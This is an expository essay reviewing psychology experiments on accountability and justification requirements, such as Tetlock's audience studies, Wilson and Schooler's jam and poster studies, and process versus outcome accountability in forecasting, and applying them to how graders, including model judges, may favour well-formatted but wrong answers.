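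Graders who rank three or more answers could make the same mistake. Suppose a grader sees the plain 490, the formatted 290 and another formatted 290 with a step missing. The complete version of the wrong answer is obviously better than the incomplete one. That judgment is easy to defend, but it isn't evidence against 490. A grader who hasn't checked the arithmetic may still rank the complete 290 first because of it.

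Simonson also studied the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it lies between two others. Options gained 17.5 percentage points on average from being in the middle. Expecting to justify the choice strengthened this effect in the pilot study but made almost no difference in the main study. Simonson suggests that the instructions were too weak at two of the three universities, and the students at his own university did show the stronger effect. This is weak evidence, because he separated the universities only after seeing the results.

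The 100 students who judged other people's choices thought that a middle option would attract less criticism, but not that it would be easier to justify. Some called people who always choose the middle "wishy washy". Avoiding criticism and having a good argument are therefore different aims. A marker who wants to avoid criticism may give the polished wrong answer, the boxed 290, a 5 or 6 out of 10 and note that the layout is good but one step is doubtful. That score helps the wrong answer, and the same score would harm a plain correct one. A grader who must choose the better of two answers can't take a middle option unless the form allows ties.

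The attraction effect may not matter much outside the laboratory. *The Limits of Attraction* identifies only five studies that report it with options that were not highly stylised. Television shoppers usually look at the picture for themselves rather than compare quality scores of 7.3 and 8.8. Graders likewise read whole answers, and a difference in quality between two answers is seldom as obvious as a difference in price. The broader claim that people prefer a choice they can defend doesn't depend on the attraction effect alone, but the size of that effect in grading is unknown.

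The easiest reason to defend can also be a substantive one. "George has 290 pears, not 90" is at least as hard to dispute as a difference in price, and it holds for every audience. A grader who has found the error has an excellent reason to choose 490, and should hold to that choice more firmly when expecting questions. A grader who has missed it needs another indisputable fact, and "this answer shows every step, while the other has only two lines" will do. Finding the error takes a calculation, whereas length and headings are visible at a glance. A justification requirement can therefore strengthen a preference for whichever undeniable difference the grader happened to notice.

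### Features that are easy to put into words

Giving reasons can change a judgment even when nobody will read them. In an experiment by Wilson and Schooler, 49 students rated five jams that experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th for quality. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who had not analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had.

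Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria. People often don't know exactly why they like something, so they write down whatever comes to mind and sounds plausible. A student may find it easier to comment on the lumps in a jam than on its flavour, then rate the jam as if lumps were important.

The MIT Press Reader gives several reasons for caution. Most participants tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have been describing faded memories. Five people in an early version wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, though five is too few to be conclusive. Participants may also have adjusted their ratings to match their reasons in order to appear consistent. Most people also lack the vocabulary to describe jam as well as a trained taster can.

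A later experiment avoided the problem of memory by leaving the objects in view. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 women two art posters, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous ones. Twenty-two of the women wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, on sheets that the experimenter then threw away. All the women could take one poster home, and they chose it unobserved. Of the 21 women who hadn't analysed their reasons, 20 chose an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

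The experiment also addressed the objection that experts have no authority over other people's tastes. About three and a half weeks later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the women's original preferences had returned once they were no longer thinking about the reasons.

Wilson and Schooler's study of college course choices comes closer to grading, because the students chose from information about each option. The researchers asked some of the 243 students to analyse their reasons and others to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion, which was based on other students' evaluations of the courses, than the choices of students who did neither. Evaluating every attribute seems to have made the courses look more alike. A grading form that requires comments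 on accuracy, structure, tone and completeness sets a similar task, and could make a decisive error look like one consideration among four.

Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little*, repeated the course study with some changes. Students who reflected on their decisions processed less of the information and were generally worse at distinguishing important information from unimportant information. They also reported that they had not weighted the information as they should have, which makes it less likely that they simply had different but equally sensible priorities.

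Giving reasons did harm in these experiments because the students' first impressions were good. Students who only tasted the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, so moving away from that first impression made ratings worse. A grader's first impression may come from the boxed equations, and looking for reasons could then improve the verdict by leading the grader to the arithmetic. Mathematical errors, unlike tastes, are also easy to describe once found. A grader can write "It uses 90 pears where it should use 290" as easily as "clearly laid out".

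Graders who must give reasons are more likely to favour presentation when a real difference in quality is hard to describe. Suppose two explanations of percentages are both correct, but one clears up what confuses beginners. An experienced teacher may sense that it is better without being able to say why. If required to give a reason, the teacher may look for a difference that is easier to name, notice that the other explanation has headings and a summary, and choose that one instead.

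Knowledge of the subject may protect graders from this. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not those of people who knew a lot. The knowledgeable people thought of reasons that agreed with one another and were more likely to reflect what they already believed. A mathematics teacher can draw on similar knowledge when justifying a grade for the fruit sum.

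## Known audiences and prior commitments

People have less reason to look for objections to their own view if they know what their audience thinks or have already taken a position they must defend. Tetlock and colleagues tested both conditions in their 1989 experiment on political opinions. They expected people to adopt the views of a known audience. They expected those who had already committed themselves to engage in defensive bolstering, or thinking up reasons why they are right and their critics are wrong.

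### Thinking before and after taking a position

Some participants in the experiment were anonymous, some did not know their partner's politics, and others knew that their partner was liberal on all four issues or conservative on all four. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and the other half marked their opinions first. Accountable participants in both halves knew from the start that they would have to justify those opinions.

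The table gives average opinions, where higher numbers are more liberal, and the average integrative complexity of people's thoughts.

| Audience | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
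| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When people wrote their thoughts first, they moved towards their partner's position, by about 0.7 points if the partner was liberal and 0.4 if the partner was conservative. The shift towards conservative partners was probably smaller because most participants and the people around them were liberal.

People who marked their opinions first hardly changed them. This surprised the researchers, who had predicted that people would agree with an audience almost automatically. Participants seem instead to have used the time to imagine how their partner saw each issue, and to have partly persuaded themselves. When the researchers controlled for the thoughts people had written down, the shift toward the partner's view shrank but did not disappear. More time to think may therefore not protect graders from a reader's known preferences, because a marker with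 more time can find better reasons why the head of department would like the boxed 290.

The complexity scores support the prediction about bolstering. Among people who expected to talk to someone of unknown politics, complexity averaged 2.05 when they wrote their thoughts first and 1.39 when they marked their opinions first. The first group's thoughts were more complex than those of anonymous participants, and the second group's were less complex. The order made no reliable difference for anonymous participants.

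Thoughts written after an opinion can't have influenced it, and these people may have been rehearsing for the conversation. The scores therefore don't show that bolstering made anyone's opinion worse. The harm would come later, if people defending a mistake fail to correct it. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to commit more resources to a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

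A first impression can be hard to correct even for someone who hasn't stated it. Fredholm (1998), in *Effects of Dual Accountability and Purpose of Appraisal on Accuracy*, describes how the order of the evidence in Tetlock's murder case still swayed people who learned only after reading it that they would have to justify their judgment.

A grading form that asks for a choice and then for reasons may also lead markers to defend their choice. Suppose a marker picks the 290 answer at a glance and notices, while writing the reasons, that the pears don't add up. The marker can change the verdict, or keep it and write that the answer shows every step. Changing it should be easier if nobody has seen the first choice, although Tetlock and colleagues did not test private commitments that people later had to defend. Whether the verdict or the reasons come first may also matter for model judges.

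### Raters who know what the reader thinks

Workplace appraisals are closer to grading than political opinions are, because one person scores another's work and may have to explain the score. Klimoski and Inks (1990), in *Accountability forces in performance appraisal*, showed some raters a subordinate's favourable or unfavourable self-assessment. Some raters expected to discuss their ratings with the subordinate face to face, others expected to give written feedback, and the rest expected neither. According to Fredholm, raters gave the highest scores after a favourable self-assessment and the lowest after an unfavourable one. Those who expected a face-to-face meeting also gave higher scores than those who were not accountable.

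These are two separate effects, and only the second clearly comes from accountability. Raters may have treated the self-assessment as information about the work, which they would have used even if they expected no meeting. *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007) describes a later version with business students. When the subordinate's work was poor, seeing a self-rating and expecting to give feedback each raised the scores, and the two together raised them most. Neither had a reliable effect when the work was good.

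*Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002), a study of 261 students, also found that self-assessments affected scores only when the work was poor. Objective information about normal performance influenced scores more than self-assessments did, which suggests that raters cared about a source's credibility as well as whom they had to face.

The difference between poor and good work fits a wish to avoid an unpleasant conversation, since good news doesn't need softening. Fredholm cites interviews from 1987 in which executives said they inflated ratings to avoid confrontations and considered this a legitimate way to manage people. In grading, the pressure would be greatest when a student who gave a wrong answer will read the reasons. A grader won't have to face an AI whose answer was wrong, but the developers who read the reasons may be hoping that the system does well.

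Knowing a supervisor's opinion can also push ratings down. In *The social context of accountability*, a study at Virginia Tech, Corrigan (1994) had 191 women rate an interviewer's performance after telling half of them that the supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively. Women who knew this and were also accountable gave harsher and less accurate ratings than the other groups, including women who knew the supervisor's view but were not accountable. If raters had merely treated that view as evidence, it should have affected accountable and unaccountable women about equally.

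The loss of accuracy was in elevation, which compares a rater's average score with the average correct score. In an example from Fredholm's materials, expert raters gave a lecturer 5.00 for knowledge, 5.25 for organisation, 3.42 for delivery and 4.17 for relevance on a seven-point scale, an average of 4.46. Someone who takes one point off every score still puts the lecturer's strengths and weaknesses in the right order, but has an elevation error of (3.46 − 4.46)² = 1. A uniform shift wouldn't change which of two answers wins, because both lose a point. But knowing that the reader likes headings could change a grader's choice of winner, because only one of the answers may have them.

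Stamoulis (1993), another Virginia Tech researcher, was less sure that accountability causes such shifts. In *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings*, Stamoulis led students to expect that they would justify their ratings to one of their actual professors, and included a control group for shifts in judgment. Results from that group raised questions about Tetlock's conclusions. The 1989 experiment leaves room for doubt because its anonymous participants heard nothing about a partner's politics, so some of the shift might have occurred even without a conversation to prepare for.

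*Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995) describes an experiment in which some students were told that earlier ratings of their subordinates had been too low. Those who had to justify their own ratings then scored the subordinates more favourably than those who had heard the same thing but were not accountable. Fredholm reports that accountable students were also generally more attentive and took better notes. An employer who sees careful notes therefore can't assume that the grade is independent of what the grader thought the employer wanted.

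Other students in the experiment learned that earlier raters had scored women lower than men, and that they should raise women's scores to correct for this. Accountability had no clear effect in this group. Fredholm says the researchers attribute this to the difficulty of justifying such ratings. People may conform more readily when they have a respectable reason to give, such as "clear and well organised".

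People who move towards an audience's view may return to their old one once the audience has gone. Tetlock calls these "elastic-band shifts" in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, an interview by Beck. A grader might privately prefer the plain 490 but record a win for the formatted 290. If a developer trains a system on the recorded grades, the grader's private opinion does not affect the training.

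### Conforming to a way of reasoning

A reader who has no opinion about a particular answer may still influence a grader if the reader is known to respect certain kinds of reasons. Brown (1999) studied this in *Do the Right Thing* with account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies. In a simulated meeting, they judged 12 advertisements privately, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Some expected to be accountable for their predictions.

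Account managers and researchers who were held accountable gave the research more weight than colleagues who were not, while accountable creative staff gave it less. Brown calls this "policy bolstering", meaning that people favour the way of deciding that their own department values. Supervisors in account service and research tend to like numbers and analysis, and those in creative departments empathy and personal judgment.

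A simple formula shows how this can drive people apart:

prediction = w × research + (1 − w) × private judgment

Suppose the research points to a score of 7 and everyone's private judgment is 3. If everyone weights the two equally (w = 0.5), they all predict 5. If accountability raises w to 0.7 for a researcher and lowers it to 0.3 for a designer, they predict 5.8 and 4.2. In this invented example, the two disagree about an advertisement only because each wants to give reasons that their own colleagues will accept.

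When the research was a poor guide to what consumers would like, accountable advertising staff relied more on their own judgment rather than blindly following their department's style. But accountability also made them more confident in their predictions, accurate or not. In Tetlock and Kim's personality task, by contrast, accountability brought participants' confidence closer to their success rate. One possible explanation is that the advertising staff had professional habits to fall back on, and felt surer of a prediction once they had a familiar argument for it.

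The same could happen when graders believe that the reader of their reasons likes thorough, well-organised answers. They may pick up this belief from a training session, model answers with neat headings, or the reader's own writing style. A reader who has never expressed a view may still not count as an unknown audience because, as Tetlock and colleagues point out, people may move towards their best guess of what the audience thinks. A grader who already leans towards the longer answer then has a second reason to choose it, and can describe both reasons as attention to quality.

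None of these experiments measured a preference for formatting or length. A researcher could measure one with pairs of equally good answers, varying separately whether graders know the reader's taste and whether they must justify their verdicts. Suppose the signed bias score is 0.30 with neither, 0.35 when graders only know the taste, 0.30 when they only have to justify their verdicts, and 0.50 with both. Knowing the taste would then add 0.05 without a justification requirement and 0.20 with one. The 0.15 difference would come from conforming to the reader rather than from treating the reader's taste as useful information.

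### A reader known to value correctness

If graders try to please their readers, an employer could appoint a reader who cares only about correctness and tell the graders so. To please that reader, a grader would have to work out the correct answer.

This proposal departs less from the favourable conditions set out by Lerner and Tetlock than it first appears to. Graders would know what the reader values but not which answer the reader thinks is correct, so they couldn't save effort by copying the reader's verdict, as they could if the reader let slip that 290 looked right.

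In Mero and Motowidlo's experiment, one group heard that earlier ratings had been too high to show differences in performance and that they should rate as accurately as possible. According to Fredholm, accountable raters complied with this pressure too. But the most accurate ratings came from accountable students who hadn't been told what kind of rating their supervisor wanted. Asking for accuracy may therefore work no better than not stating a preference.

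Corrigan found that expecting feedback on their justifications helped participants who also expected a reward for ratings close to the true performance scores. Hearing the supervisor's negative view no longer made them process the information less well. Corrigan had not predicted this result, so it should be replicated before an employer relies on it.

In *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, Doyle compared raters held accountable for accuracy with raters held accountable in a way that encouraged them to please. The 150 participants rated videos of four trainers under one of these conditions or anonymously. Those accountable for accuracy did better than the anonymous raters on one of four measures, differential elevation, which is how well raters capture overall differences between the people they rate. Their advantage over raters under pressure to please was not quite statistically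 significant.

Differential elevation is relevant to grading because choosing the better of two answers depends on the difference between them. But testing four measures raises the risk of a false positive. If the measures were independent and each had a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

People can also reach a better decision through conformity, without thinking harder. Fredholm describes a 1992 study by Simonson and Nye on the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because one has already spent money on it. Accountable people were less prone to this error, but they did not consider more relevant information. Simonson and Nye concluded that these people wanted to avoid criticism. This motive reduced the error because they could guess which decision a critic would accept. Graders of a hard question usually can't guess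 which answer is correct, so wanting to avoid criticism won't lead them to it unless they check the answers.

If a grader already faces an audience with a known interest, an employer could add a second reader whose views are unknown. Fredholm tested this by having women watch and rate a teaching assistant's lecture. All expected to meet the assistant, who would presumably want a good rating. Some were also told that a faculty member would review their ratings, and others were told that they would have to meet the faculty member as well.

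The average squared elevation error was 1.14 without a faculty reader, 0.77 with a review and 0.78 with a meeting. The typical error therefore fell from about 1.07 points to 0.88 on the seven-point scale. Women who expected a faculty reader were also better at recognising what the assistant had done in the lecture, but no better at telling the assistant's strong areas from the weak ones. A second reader might thus make graders less generous overall without helping them see that a well-presented answer is wrong.

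Graders will learn from any reader's actions as well as from official statements about correctness. Suppose a reader questions 30 of every 100 verdicts in favour of a short answer, but only 10 of every 100 in favour of a long one. Graders will soon notice that choosing the long answer causes less trouble. The reader can avoid teaching them this by choosing verdicts to question at random and asking about the arithmetic in both kinds of answer.

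## Answering for the procedure or for the result

A reader who questions randomly chosen verdicts can hold graders accountable for the process, by asking how they decided, or for the outcome, by asking whether they were right. Graders who expect to be asked about the process need a method they can describe, while those who expect to be asked about the outcome need the correct verdict, however they reach it.

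*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that supporters of process accountability consider it unfair and inefficient to judge people by results they can't control. A grader's results depend partly on luck. Suppose one grader tosses a coin to choose between two answers and another chooses correctly 80% of the time. Over ten verdicts, the coin-tosser has a 17% chance of getting at least seven right, and the better grader has a 12% chance of getting fewer than seven right. An employer who looks only at those ten results could keep the wrong grader.

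Asking people about their process also gives them some idea of what to do. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, who compared the two kinds of accountability in 1996, likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, who already wants a hit and learns nothing about how to get one. They also suggested that answering for results causes stress, which makes people think less flexibly. That explanation has little support so far. In *Hour of Judgment*, a thesis on accountability, Sluga knew of only one study that had measured stress, and it found similar levels under both kinds.

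Pressure for results can also lead people to abandon a good rule because it sometimes fails. De Langhe, in *Contingencies*, describes a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which participants guessed from three course grades whether a student had graduated with honours. The researchers gave them a simple rule and told them it would be right 70% of the time. Participants whose evaluation and pay depended on accuracy departed from the rule more often than the others and did worse. Departing from the rule lowers accuracy when people can't tell which cases are exceptions. Someone who goes against it in 30% of cases chosen blindly will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

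Supporters of outcome accountability reply that people who answer for their methods can use accepted practice as an excuse for poor results. Patil and colleagues add that laboratory experiments may overstate the benefits of process accountability. Participants usually don't know which methods the researchers approve of, so they have to think for themselves. Employees usually know which methods are approved and may follow one even if it is bad. If a grading manual includes clear headings among its criteria, a marker who followed it can defend accepting the 290 answer to the fruit sum without having checked the pears.

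Some of the apparent benefit of answering for the process could also come from feeling respected. According to Patil and colleagues, people held accountable for the process in the experiments typically expected an interview about their thinking, which suggests that somebody values it, while people accountable for outcomes often expected only a score or a bonus.

### Better probabilities, but not always better judgments

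Siegel-Jacobs and Yates ran two experiments using judgments about other people's attitudes, with more mixed results than later summaries often suggest. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, report that process accountability improved calibration in the first experiment and discrimination in the second, but did not improve accuracy.

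Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. A grader who is right on 70% of verdicts and always claims to be 70% sure is perfectly calibrated. But because that confidence is the same for every verdict, it shows no discrimination and is useless for deciding which verdicts to send to a colleague.

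Participants who answered for the process were also more consistent than those who answered for outcomes. A consistent grader gives the same answer the same grade on Monday and on Friday, which makes grades fairer between students. But a consistent grader can still be biased, for example by adding a point for headings every time.

The participants held accountable for their process also used irrelevant information more often, as one would expect from the dilution effect. But Sluga notes that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference between process and outcome accountability in how much information people gathered. So asking people about their process may change how they use information without making them look for more.

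### Rules and remembered cases

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, argued that the benefit depends on the task. People can judge something by weighting its features and adding them up, or by comparing it with cases they remember. In an example from Hoffmann and colleagues, a teacher grading essays may weigh coherent reasoning against writing style, while a tutor may compare each essay with example cases from the professor. Weights are easier to explain, so expecting to explain a judgment might encourage people to use them.

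In the first of three studies, 131 students predicted the popularity of mobile phones for elderly people from the phones' colour, shape and number of buttons. They made 120 predictions and learned the actual popularity after each one. Before starting, half heard that their evaluation would depend on how well they justified their strategy in an interview, and the other half heard that it would depend only on accuracy. All signed a form allowing the researchers to show the students' evaluations to other participants and instructors.

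For some students, each feature made a fixed contribution to popularity:

popularity = 1 + 3a + 2b + c

Here a, b and c are 1 if the phone has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the researchers added a small random error. For the other students, the researchers transformed this score so that phones in the middle of the range were the most popular:

new popularity = 7 − ⅔ × (old popularity − 4)²

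A phone with none of the features then scores 1, and adding feature a raises the score to 7. But a phone with features b and c scores 7, and adding feature a lowers the score to 1. No fixed weight for feature a fits both cases, so students had to remember combinations of features.

Students held accountable for their process predicted more accurately than those held accountable for outcomes when the features added up. When the features interacted, the two groups did about equally well. A second study with 87 students had the same pattern. The average error on the additive task was 2.46 with process accountability and 2.73 with outcome accountability, on a scale from 0 to 10. De Langhe found no significant difference for interacting features in either study, although Patil and colleagues describe outcome accountability as better in that case.

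The benefit also depended on the person. In the second study, only students with lower scores on a test of abstract reasoning did better under process accountability. In the third, which had 86 students and used only the additive task, the benefit went to students who described themselves as less inclined to think analytically. Their predictions also fitted a formula with fixed weights more closely. The others apparently used such weights without prompting, so an employer with analytically minded graders might gain little by asking about their methods.

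Grading for correctness can resemble either version of the phone task. If accuracy, completeness and clarity each earn separate marks, fixed weights work. But clear steps improve a correct answer, while in a wrong one they may only make the error more convincing. A grader who always awards two points for them then makes the same mistake as a student who always adds three points for a red phone. The experiments suggest that asking the grader to explain the method won't correct this.

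Sluga repeated the additive task at the same university, with de Langhe reviewing the materials. Process accountability again did better, but by only about half as much, and the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. Sluga also tested a version in which two of the phones' four features were irrelevant. The advantage of process accountability did not clearly change, so there was no sign of the extra dilution that Tetlock and Boettger had found, perhaps because the students saw each phone's actual popularity and could learn which features to ignore, whereas Tetlock and Boettger's participants never found out whether Robert's tennis was related to his grades.

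None of de Langhe's three studies included people who answered for neither process nor outcome, so the results could mean either that answering for the process improves judgment or that answering for outcomes harms it. An employer considering introducing a justification requirement needs to know which is true.

### Justifying 20 judgments out of 250

Hoffmann and colleagues provided the missing comparison. In their first experiment, 144 people estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the number of spots and the length of the legs, antennae and wings. The features interacted, so remembering earlier bugs worked better than weighting each feature. Participants practised on 25 bugs, each shown ten times.

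One group had to justify 20 of these estimates in writing, at random points, so that another person could reach the same estimate from the description without being told the number. The closer the other person came, the better the writer's chance of winning a €50 voucher. Participants didn't know in advance which estimates they would have to justify, so they had a reason to think about every one. A second group broke 20 of their estimates down into the amount of poison each feature contributed, and a third group did neither.

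The researchers expected justification to push people towards fixed weights and so make their estimates worse. In a final test on 15 new bugs, the typical error was 6.2 in the justification group, 5.7 in the group that divided its estimates and 5.5 in the third group. These differences are small compared with the variation between people. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.18, so the results were about 5.5 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. For the choice of strategy it was 0.002, so those results were about 500 times as likely if the groups did not differ.

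The second experiment used an additive task, in which justification should have helped. Among the 110 participants, those who had to justify their estimates had an average error of 6.2 in the final test, compared with 5.8 for the rest. The Bayes factor for an improvement was 0.09, which is evidence of about 11 to 1 against one. Justification also did not lead more people to use fixed weights (78% did so with justification and 87% without).

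Justifying an estimate did lower participants' confidence in it. After each estimate, participants said how far off they thought it was. When they had just written a justification, they expected an error about 0.2 standard deviations larger than on the trials before and after. Dividing the estimate among the features had no such effect. The doubt came after participants had entered the estimate, too late to improve it, and was gone by the next trial. Graders might make better use of such doubts if the grading form let them revise a verdict after explaining it.

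People who gave reasons more often in their justifications, or gave more informative ones, did not make noticeably more accurate estimates. Independent raters found an actual reason in 70% of the justifications they examined from the first experiment and 56% of those from the second. Many of the others only described the bug.

Requiring justification may have added little because everyone also received feedback and pay. After every practice estimate, participants learned the correct value and earned up to 20 points, and those who did well by the end of training received an extra payment. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that all the groups were therefore to some extent accountable for outcomes. In the first experiment, about 80% of the justification group and 88% of the third group earned the extra payment, so most people had learned the task well.

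Feedback alone probably doesn't explain the null result, since de Langhe's students also received it after every prediction and the two groups still differed. But the students who answered for the process had less reason to care about accuracy itself, whereas all of Hoffmann's participants earned money for it. Hoffmann's participants also justified only 8% of their practice estimates and expected a written review, not an interview. Graders of open-ended answers often receive neither feedback nor pay for accuracy, and might gain more from having to explain themselves. But without feedback, they couldn't learn that their explanations were wrong.

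Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability looked better in earlier studies because outcome accountability does harm. But they also cite experiments by Ashton in 1990 and 1992 in which stating reasons improved accuracy on additive tasks even without social pressure. And a much longer experiment showed that outcome accountability doesn't always do harm.

### Ten months of forecasting

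Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament from August 2014 to June 2015. Participants estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test, and could update their forecasts until each question closed. All had 90 minutes of training in good forecasting practice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts, for the process they used to make them, or for both equally.

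Forecasters who answered for the process received a monthly score. Half of it came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful each person's written explanations were. The other half measured activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts, reading news stories and including links. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not exactly which activities it included.

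The researchers measured error with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The table shows the error of each group's average forecast and how often reading an explanation led another forecaster to change a prediction.

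| Accountable for | Error of the group's average forecast | Readings that changed a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The advantage of outcome accountability was smaller for people working alone. Those held to outcome accountability had Brier scores that were better by only 0.018 on average, and a second measure of error showed no reliable difference. The gap appeared mainly on questions from later in the tournament, which suggests that people who answered for accuracy learned more from their results. Dropout may have affected the comparison, since 86% of those working alone with outcome accountability stayed to the end, compared with 78% of those with process accountability.

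Chang and colleagues also report a much larger error, 0.411, for people who were not accountable at all. That figure is weak evidence about the effect of accountability, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to this group and its members had no training.

Explanations from people held accountable for their process were about 29% more likely to change a reader's forecast than those from people held accountable for outcomes. When readers changed a forecast, they moved in the right direction 85% of the time, and the average improvement was the same for both groups' explanations.

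The problem may have been how the process was scored. Forecasters who reported using the recommended practices were more accurate in all three groups, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them did worst. Perhaps good forecasters tend to use these practices, but rewarding people for using them doesn't improve their forecasts. Similarly, markers who write long comments may be more careful, but paying markers for long comments will mostly lengthen the comments rather than make the marking more careful.

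### Graders with and without an answer key

Some graders work under conditions like those in the tournament. If a calculation has a known total or a program can be run against tests, an employer can tell graders how often they were right so they can learn. The check has to cover enough verdicts, because a grader who tosses a coin has a 17% chance of getting at least 7 out of 10 right, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting at least 70 out of 100 right.

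Outcome accountability can also teach graders to rely on presentation. If the formatted answer is correct in most of the checked pairs, a grader who always chooses it can outscore one who checks the arithmetic but often makes mistakes. Feedback would then reward the first grader and encourage the second to stop checking. The employer can avoid this by making sure the formatted answer is wrong in half the checked pairs. The same precaution applies when developers train a model judge on whether its verdicts are right.

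For a letter of advice or an essay, a reader can usually examine only the grader's procedure. The findings on bugs and forecasts are a reason not to judge that procedure by how good the explanation sounds. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that more detailed questions might help people reflect on how they judge. For the fruit sum, "What total did you get when you worked it out yourself?" is harder to answer with praise for the layout than "Why did you choose this answer?" For a claim about a drug's side effects, a reader could ask which source the grader consulted and what it said, but no comparable question settles whether one piece of advice is wiser than another.

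An employer can also combine the two kinds of accountability by hiding some answers with known verdicts among the rest. The employer would then judge graders by their results on the hidden answers and by their procedure on all of them. In the tournament, individuals accountable for both were about as accurate as those accountable only for outcomes, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as those of individuals accountable only for process. But the hidden answers need to resemble the others. If they are all answers to arithmetic problems, graders may learn to check every sum and still judge advice by how fluently it reads.

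## Experiments with teachers, managers and judges who had to justify their verdicts

Other researchers have used tasks closer to grading than forecasting world events or estimating the poison in imaginary bugs. They have asked teachers to grade tests, employees to cut a colleague's bonus and judges to sentence a defendant. Most of these experiments change one fact that should make no difference, such as the name on a test, and measure the gap between verdicts on the two versions. If the gap is smaller among people who have to justify their verdicts, the requirement has probably reduced that bias.

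### Essays and pupils

In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) asked trainee teachers to grade an essay. They varied the writer's ethnic origin, how much time the trainees had, and whether the trainees expected someone to evaluate their grades. "Freezing" means that people who have reached a judgment become less aware of evidence against it. The results supported Kruglanski and Freund's predictions that time pressure would make trainees rely more on a stereotype about the writer and that fear of being found wrong would make them rely on it less.

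Only the essay's supposed author varied, so the essay's quality can't explain a difference in grades. But expecting an evaluation is different from having to give reasons. The trainees may have read more carefully because someone might catch a mistake, and an employer could get that benefit from spot checks without asking for written comments.

Kruglanski and Freund also predicted that time pressure would matter more to people who expected an evaluation. People who worry about mistakes can do little to avoid them in a rush, and others have little use for extra time. An employer who requires justifications without allowing more time per answer may therefore see little benefit.

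High stakes may reduce bias even when no one is evaluating the grader. In *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, a later set of three experiments, people relied less on their first impressions when a mistake would do more harm to the person they were judging. This makes an experiment with experienced German teachers harder to interpret, because the stakes differed between its groups.

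Krolak-Schwerdt, Böhmer and Gräsel (2013), in *The impact of accountability on teachers’ assessments of student performance*, gave 32 secondary school teachers a description of a boy's behaviour in class and his completed German and mathematics tests. Half the teachers read about a boy with a Turkish first name and a Turkish father, and the other half about a boy with a German first name. Both groups saw the same tests. In a preliminary study, 47 teachers and education students had given each test an average grade of 3.5 on a scale from 1 (very good) to 7 (very bad).

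| Test and teachers | Turkish name | German name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, not accountable | 4.00 | 2.83 | 1.17 |
| German, accountable | 3.12 | 3.00 | 0.12 |
| Mathematics, not accountable | 3.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics, accountable | 3.38 | 3.25 | 0.13 |

Teachers who were not accountable graded the Turkish pupil about one point worse than the German pupil for the same work, and this gap almost disappeared among accountable teachers. Much of the gap came from generosity to the German pupil. In mathematics, the teachers who were not accountable gave the Turkish pupil the 3.5 his test deserved but graded the German pupil one point too generously. The accountable teachers graded the two boys alike but too generously, by 0.4 to 0.5 points on the German test.

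However, the two groups of teachers did different tasks. Those in the "accountable" group imagined that a pupil's parents were moving house and wanted advice on which type of secondary school suited their child. The others imagined that a new pupil had joined their class and formed a first impression. In another preliminary study, with 36 teachers, those given the first task rated their accountability at 89%, compared with 55% for those given the second. But Krolak-Schwerdt and colleagues acknowledge that a school recommendation also matters more to the child and demands more accuracy. None of the teachers had to explain a grade to a real person.

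Each group also had only eight teachers, so one teacher changing a grade by one point would move the group's average by 0.125, which equals the gap that remained among accountable teachers.

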